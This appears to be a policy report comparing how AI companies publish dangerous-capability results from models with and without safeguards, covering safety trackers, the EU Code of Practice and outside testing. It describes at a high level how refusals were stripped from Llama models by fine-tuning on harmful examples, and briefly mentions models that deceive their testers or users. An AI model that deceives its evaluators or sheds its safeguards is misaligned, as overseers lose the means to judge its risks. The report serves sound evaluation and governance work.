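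Stein-Perlman ranked DeepMind first and OpenAI next, with Anthropic level with OpenAI or slightly behind it, and Meta far below the other three. He endorsed this order only weakly and noted that reasonable people disagreed with it.

Stein-Perlman's ranking is compatible with the finding that Google published only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5, because helpful-only testing was one item on a long list. Developers also got credit in the ranking for explaining their tests clearly, which they can do even when the tested model refuses. DeepMind did best of the three leading companies at covering different threats, explaining its methods and reporting its results. It had also made some of its tests public so other developers could use them. It did worst at giving outside evaluators access before release.

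He asked all three companies to improve their elicitation. He did not compare the quality of individual tests, though he thought it might matter more than anything he did compare, because one good test is more useful than many bad ones.

His table of companies' practices was also limited because he sometimes had to infer what a company did. He recorded that Anthropic used *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model reasons in steps before it answers. No document stated this outright, but Anthropic's policy, its test report and his conversations with staff all implied it. Anthropic later said that some of its tests had lacked this basic technique. An outsider could make the same mistake about whether a model was helpful-only.

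### The 2025 scorecard

Stein-Perlman announced a new version of AI Lab Watch in May 2025, in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He had rewritten the content from scratch. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave these scores for the three leading companies in mid-July:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing scheming by models | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
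| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| **Overall** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** |

Meta scored 5% overall, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

Pre-mitigation results fit best under Stein-Perlman's risk assessment category, though no category is specifically about them. For risk assessment, Stein-Perlman looked for tests and uplift experiments that show whether a model has dangerous capabilities or how close it is to having them. Publishing the results would also fit under sharing information about risks.

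OpenAI beat DeepMind in both of these categories. If only these two counted and kept their relative weights, Anthropic would score about 42%, OpenAI 32% and DeepMind 25%. DeepMind's lead over OpenAI in the overall score comes mostly from safety research, planning and work on scheming. The two category scores are therefore a better guide than the overall ranking to which company discloses more about dangerous capabilities.

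Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute.

He launched a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, at about the same time, which covered only companies' dangerous-capability tests. He described it as almost the only analysis of its kind. His launch examples were about weak elicitation and unexplained conclusions, and none raised complaints about refusals or which version a company had tested.

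One example was Google's hacking tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges and crossed the alert threshold, but Google did not publish the threshold. Google also tested the model without internet access and mentioned no other tools. Stein-Perlman expected the model to do much better with more tools. He had heard that Google allowed at least ten attempts at each challenge, but the model card did not give a number.

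He also criticised Anthropic for running only four trials of one task with widely varying results. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. He thought this should be easy, but that better elicitation and real accountability would be harder.

These criticisms apply equally to pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores, so a tracker that checked only for refusals would miss much of the problem.

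Neither AI Lab Watch nor AI Safety Claims Analysis covers models released after September 2025. Stein-Perlman announced that he had stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch as of that month, though he might return to it or hand it over. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI Lab Watch was last updated on 15 September and AI Safety Claims Analysis on 1 September. Google published its detailed report on Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta released Muse Spark, after those dates.

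### SaferAI's ratings of promises

SaferAI rates companies on what they promise to do. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. It rated no company's risk management better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in its first ratings in October 2024. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

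*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a longer study from the same organisation, explains the method and assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. All six authors worked at SaferAI when they did the research. Scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The five companies also covered by the July ratings scored within two points of their results there, so the study should be read as a fuller account of the same approach rather than as independent confirmation.

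SaferAI's first ratings used all public documents, including system cards. Stelling and colleagues used only the frameworks, for three reasons. A framework is a lasting commitment, while a system card may describe something a company did once. Counting every document would also favor companies that publish more. And system cards vary in detail even within one company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

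This approach makes the scores a poor guide to what is in system cards. Four of the criteria come closest to the question of pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results:

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to think that elicitation is thorough enough | OpenAI, 90% | Anthropic and Microsoft 75%; five companies 0% |
| Transparency about test results | Anthropic, 77% | OpenAI and Microsoft 64%; Google DeepMind 43% |
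| Proof that safeguards against misuse are good enough | Six companies, 25% | All others lower |
| A promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings | All companies, 0% | – |

OpenAI's high scores for elicitation and transparency are for a framework that does not require results both with and without safeguards. A company can therefore score well on both criteria without committing to report both sets of results. OpenAI's 90% for elicitation also doesn't change if a later card, such as the one for Astra, is unclear about which version of the model was tested.

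The overall scores don't show how companies differ in their commitments to post-mitigation testing. In the entry on safeguards, Stelling and colleagues report that Amazon and Microsoft, which each scored 18% overall, commit to testing models again with safeguards in place to find out whether the safeguards are adequate. OpenAI, which scored 33%, promised something similar in 2023 but later dropped it as a flawed method.

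Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share test results. They acknowledge that their method could overrate a company that makes detailed promises and breaks them, or underrate one that does more than it promises.

The scores are also out of date for some companies. The study assessed Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so its 2025 figures are no longer current.

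### Where the trackers agree and why they differ

Anthropic leads all of the trackers' overall rankings from 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI is second in all but AI Lab Watch's. The trackers rate even the leaders poorly. Anthropic's best overall results are a C+ and 35%.

This agreement is weaker evidence because the trackers share material. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, although its own panel does the scoring. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research.

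The disagreements are clearer with the results side by side. The last row shows whether the institute's Summer 2026 elicitation sheet lists model versions with fewer or no refusals.

| Assessment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, overall, July 2025 | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| AI Lab Watch, risk assessment, July 2025 | 44% | 32% | 29% | 1% | 1% |
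| SaferAI, July 2025 | 35% | 33% | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall, Summer 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Future of Life Institute, risk assessment, Summer 2026 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Versions with few or no refusals, Summer 2026 | Yes | Yes, for outside researchers | No | Yes | Yes |

Ratings of Meta and Google DeepMind vary the most between trackers. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes specific threats and contains firmer commitments on monitoring, while Google's uses phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch put Google far ahead because it also counted research and testing. Both ratings can be right because the trackers measured different things.

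Timing explains some of the other differences. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 1% for risk assessment in July 2025, before Meta published its report on Muse Spark, so the score doesn't reflect Meta's tests of a helpful-only model.

FAR.AI has since added a ranking of how well safeguards work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests of four leading models under identical conditions and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The ranking measures models with mitigations in place and uses FAR.AI's own tests instead of grading what companies disclose.

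None of these trackers regularly scores paired reporting. FAR.AI checked for both kinds of result in a one-time survey, but did not require them to come from the same test. The Future of Life Institute notes helpful-only models by risk area, not by individual score, so a company that published one helpful-only biology score would get much the same entry as one that published ten, each with a matching score from the released model.

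The trackers also don't measure how often the tested model refused, or whether a company kept the same practice from one release to the next. The STREAM standard has criteria for the tested version and its refusals, but Reed and colleagues applied it to only three cards from spring 2025. The Summer 2026 index came out too early to cover the cards for Mythos 5, Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

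## Should developers publish both results, and does any rule require it?

Bowen and colleagues wanted governments to require developers to report results from before and after mitigations. There is a strong case for running both kinds of test but a weaker one for publishing both sets of results, because some details could help attackers and developers themselves make many of the decisions that depend on the results. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring both sets of results, but most of the information it covers goes to a regulator rather than the public.

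### What each result adds to a release decision

In their detailed recommendations, Bowen and colleagues ask developers to test what a model can do without mitigations, whether the released model refuses dangerous requests, and how easily someone can get around the safeguards. Only the capability tests have to use a model without refusals, and the other tests can use different questions. A developer could therefore follow the recommendations without paired reporting, for example by publishing a helpful-only model's score on a virology test and the rate at which the released model helps with weapons requests.

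This narrows the disagreement with OpenAI, which stopped requiring repeated capability tests in 2025 because they were poor evidence that safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues praised the o1 card, which includes such tests, but their recommendations would replace them with tests of refusals and jailbreaks.

They mainly argue that the right decision depends on both a model's capability and how well it refuses. A model with no dangerous capability may be safe to release even if it refuses poorly. If a model is dangerous, the developer should keep the weights private and ensure the model has strong refusals before offering even restricted access.

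A developer therefore needs both results for the immediate release decision only if the model is dangerous without its mitigations. A developer that has convincingly shown that its model lacks a dangerous capability could argue that it has done enough. Bowen and colleagues discuss this objection in terms of *safety cases*, structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case needs only one convincing argument, either that the model lacks the ability or that its safeguards are reliable.

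They reply that tests should also help people plan. Refusal tests on a harmless model can expose a weakness before it matters, and capability tests on a well-protected model show how bad a failure of its safeguards could be. This is a good reason for a developer to run both tests, but it is a reason to publish the results only if people outside the company can use them. For example, a regulator could use them if several developers' refusal training failed in the same way.

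### The chemistry case study

Bowen and colleagues illustrated their argument with four models from 2024. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they tested the released models on about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, which tests chemistry knowledge that could be useful for weapons. Because the models almost never refused these questions, their accuracy was a rough stand-in for capability before mitigations. The researchers measured refusals with their 39 unsafe open-ended requests.

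They then treated accuracy above 60% as dangerous and compliance above 20% as too high. The table also shows how the conclusions change if the accuracy limit is 80%.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests | Conclusion with a 60% limit | Conclusion with an 80% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Possibly safe through OpenAI's servers, with restrictions | Possibly suitable for release |
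| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% | Improve safeguards before any release | Possibly suitable, but later models need better refusals |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even as open weights | Possibly suitable for release |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Possibly safe even as open weights | Possibly suitable for release |

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro supports the argument for publishing both results. o1 and GPT-4o had similar accuracy, so a capability test alone would not have separated them, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests several times as often. A refusal test alone would not have separated o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 answered far more of the chemistry questions correctly.

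The conclusions about particular models are much less reliable. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* calls the 60% and 20% thresholds arbitrary and says that the exercise is not a formal safety evaluation. The 60% limit is also hard to take literally. In the paper's own results, Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 66%, so under that limit both would have been too dangerous to release as open weights, yet anyone could already download them.

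The compliance figures also come from only 39 requests, so a rate of 10–15% means a model complied with about four to six. If a model complied with five, and the requests were a random sample of similar ones, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The test therefore can't show that the three more cautious models were below the 20% limit, although the difference between them and GPT-4o is too large for chance to explain easily.

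Multiple-choice accuracy measures what a model knows, but someone trying to make a weapon needs a procedure that works. A helpful-only model might be much better or worse at writing such procedures than its multiple-choice accuracy suggests.

### Would publication help attackers?

Developers might reasonably worry that capability scores could help people choose a model to misuse. Paired results could be especially useful for this, because a high score before mitigations and weak refusals would identify a good target. Without those results, someone with limited time for jailbreaking would have to try several models to find one.

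How much a published result helps someone misuse a model depends on what the developer publishes. A statement that a model solved 70% of a private set of virology questions contains no laboratory instructions. The questions, sample answers and a breakdown of the steps at which the model is most useful are more sensitive. A developer can withhold these and still publish the total score, the model version and the number of refusals.

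Bowen and colleagues accept that security concerns may sometimes rule out full publication. At a minimum, they want developers to say whether a model has crossed a set capability threshold, as Anthropic did for Claude 3 and 3.5. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, they suggest developers also consider publishing the raw scores, as OpenAI did for o1.

A developer that reports only whether a model has crossed a threshold for helping with weapons still tells attackers what they mainly want to know, which is whether the model can help them. Readers who follow progress lose more information than attackers do, because they can't see gains below the threshold. This form of reporting makes more sense when even the total score is sensitive, or when a test is too unreliable for its exact score to mean much.

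For more sensitive results, Bowen and colleagues propose that developers disclose their full methods and results to a trusted government body, such as an AI safety institute, which would write a public summary for the developer to include in the system card. They also want governments to have access to pre-mitigation models so that officials can run their own tests. Those tests would reduce reliance on the developer's own account of what it tested, which publication alone can't do. But the public would have to trust the institute, and the institute would need enough skilled staff to find mistakes.

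### Is the extra work worthwhile?

Building a helpful-only version takes work, but Bowen and colleagues' experiments on open models suggest that removing refusals can take little effort. They retrained five Llama models on a small set of examples, with 55 harmful requests and detailed answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of dangerous chemistry requests fell from 80% to 8%, while accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry fell only from 54% to 52%.

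Removing a model's refusals may not reveal everything it can do, so getting a good measure of capability may take more effort. When the researchers retrained Llama 3.2 3B, its refusals fell from 84% to 3%, but accuracy on the open-ended questions fell too, from 18% to 8%. If the original model had simply been withholding correct answers, accuracy should have risen. The researchers distrusted this measure because the automated grader was inconsistent, and with only 39 questions, the drop amounts to about four answers.

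A helpful-only version also creates a security risk, because it is one more copy of a valuable model and an employee could misuse it without having to jailbreak it. Bowen and colleagues recommend strict controls on who can use such versions. The added danger from theft is probably smaller, because someone who stole the ordinary weights could retrain them in much the same way.

The argument about effort is weak for developers that already build helpful-only models. Anthropic, for example, would only have to run some of the same tests on the release candidate and publish both scores. The argument is more persuasive for a small developer whose model is clearly weaker than existing ones, or for tests that rarely trigger refusals. For those tests, a developer could test the released model and report the number of refusals instead of building a helpful-only version.

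### Does another capability score matter once a model counts as dangerous?

The most difficult objection concerns models that developers already treat as dangerous, as OpenAI has done in biology since ChatGPT agent. If a model must have strong safeguards regardless of its next test score, evidence about those safeguards may be more useful than another capability score.

A simplified calculation shows how far this objection holds. Let *N* be the number of serious attempts at misuse, *b* the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, and *s* the chance that the model's help then leads to a successful attack. The expected number of successful attacks is *N* × *b* × *s*. With 1,000 attempts, a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and a 2% chance of success after that, the expected number is 0.2. If a new model raises *s* to 10% and the safeguards stay the same, the expected number rises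 to 1.

These figures are invented, and a test score is only indirect evidence about *s*. But the calculation shows why capability still matters above a threshold. Two models can both count as dangerous and have equally good safeguards, yet a safeguard failure would be five times as harmful for one as for the other.

The objection is right about priorities. If a developer has little idea whether *b* is 0.1% or 10%, testing the safeguards could change its estimate of the risk a hundredfold, while another virology benchmark probably won't. So the developer should put more of its effort into safeguards at this stage. But it should still run some tests without refusals, to estimate the damage from a failure and to check whether the model is close to the next threshold.

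None of these arguments covers every risk. Bowen and colleagues designed their proposal mainly to address misuse, and they acknowledge that capability tests may show little about a model that deceives its testers. Publishing results from before and after refusal training would not solve that problem.

### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act does not itself require results from before and after mitigations. It leaves many details to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote over several drafts. The second, which the European Commission announced in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), was close to what Bowen and colleagues wanted. As they quote it, the draft called for developers to compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". It also called for separate tests of what a model can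 do and what it tends to do, including whether it refuses dangerous requests.

The Commission published the final Code in July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models. Developers that sign the Code agree to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which must compare the risks with mitigations in place and "with the model fully elicited". The final Code no longer uses the words "without mitigations" in this comparison.

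The new wording is stricter in one respect. It requires a fully elicited model, which means using suitable tools, prompts and, where appropriate, further training, whereas a developer could have met the draft's wording by testing an unmitigated model with poor prompts. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. For open-weight models, this should include removing refusals, since users can do that themselves.

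For a closed model, the requirement is less clear. The Code says that testers should have "adequate access" to the model, including, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A developer that has never built such a version could argue that it doesn't need to. But testers must also have enough support to find and fix refusals that make a model look less capable than it is, so the developer can't ignore how refusals affect the scores.

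The Code also calls for a comparison of risks, which doesn't require two scores on the same test. A developer could describe the risk as high when the model is fully elicited and acceptable with safeguards, and support each conclusion with different evidence. The Code's closest requirement to paired reporting is that a developer with scores from several versions must describe how they compare.

The Code's requirements for safeguards follow much the same reasoning as the objection about dangerous models. The more a decision to release a model depends on a particular mitigation, the more thoroughly the developer must test that mitigation, including against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model.

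The public sees much less than the AI Office:

| Information | What the AI Office receives | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Estimates, reasons and the comparison with a fully elicited model | A high-level description of the results, if publication is necessary |
| Test results | All results relevant to understanding the risks, with methods and scoring | No specific scores |
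| Examples | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test | None |
| Safeguards | A description, their limitations and how they meet the Code's requirements | A high-level description, if publication is necessary |
| Redactions | Only those that national security laws require | Removals to protect safeguards, security and sensitive commercial information |

The Code requires developers to publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They don't need to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier reference model. Developers may publish the full report, but the Code doesn't require it.

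This arrangement resembles the confidential disclosure that Bowen and colleagues suggested for sensitive results, but they wanted the government body to write the public summary. Under the Code, the developer writes it, so the public gets no independent account of the unpublished scores unless the AI Office or an outside tester provides one.

The AI Office also has to be able to use what it receives. When the Code was published, the experts who led the drafting of this chapter urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and hire faster. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5–15 companies.

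Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the rules took effect. The Act also gives the EU power to test models itself, with access to source code where necessary, so regulators don't have to rely entirely on what companies submit.

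### California, New York and OpenAI's governance framework

California's governor vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing critical harm. Bowen and colleagues point out that the bill didn't explicitly require results from before and after mitigations, although the board it would have created might later have asked for them.

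California then adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI explains how it intends to comply in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. The company treats the document as the framework SB 53 requires, and says it will also produce a "Transparency Report" on each covered model and report critical safety incidents. The document mentions no duty under SB 53 to test a model without refusals or to publish both results. This is OpenAI's account of its own duties, and a court or regulator might read the law differently.

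New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not cover the system cards that developers published in 2026. OpenAI does not list the act among the rules its framework is designed to meet.

OpenAI's promise about model reports is also general. OpenAI says it will document the results of its risk assessments and mitigations in a Safety and Security Model Report, the same document it calls a Transparency Report for California. It also says it publishes details of these assessments in system cards or other reports when it launches a model. It does not specify which version of the model the scores will come from, or promise results both with and without safeguards. The promise adds little to the publication commitment in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

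In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it applies "appropriate safety margins". For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This partly answers Stein-Perlman's criticism that the Preparedness Framework lacked a margin for better elicitation, but OpenAI gives no figure for the margin.

The governance framework also covers two subjects that OpenAI no longer tracks under the Preparedness Framework: manipulation, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI therefore probably won't publish paired scores on either. It thinks that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

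### Which outside testers have had reduced safeguards?

Outside testers could provide the comparison that developers leave out, if they had suitable versions of the models. In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that testers usually didn't have them. METR's tests of o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the UK AI Safety Institute's tests of four unnamed models, all used post-mitigation versions. The researchers suggested that this might be because testers had limited access to other versions.

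Access has since improved for some testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside evaluators model versions with few or no trained refusals, and Google has let testers turn off its safety filters.

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) explained that both companies had relaxed some "model-external" safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes the same arrangement for Anthropic's side. The models kept their refusal training, so these were not helpful-only tests. The companies mainly studied how the models behave, such as whether they deceive users or go along with misuse, and OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as exact comparisons.

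Even without those safeguards, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time on OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI attributed this to the models' awareness of their own uncertainty rather than to concern about harm. Testers measuring what a model can do therefore have to check why it declined, as well as whether its safety filters were off.

The EU Code could make outside testing more regular. It requires independent evaluators unless a model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the developer can't find anyone qualified, and it entitles them to adequate access, just as it does internal teams. OpenAI says in its governance framework only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. The Code also asks developers to include any available outside evaluations in the Model Report, but lets the evaluators control publication. An evaluator with both versions of a model could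 therefore publish both scores itself, unless its confidentiality agreement with the developer forbids it.
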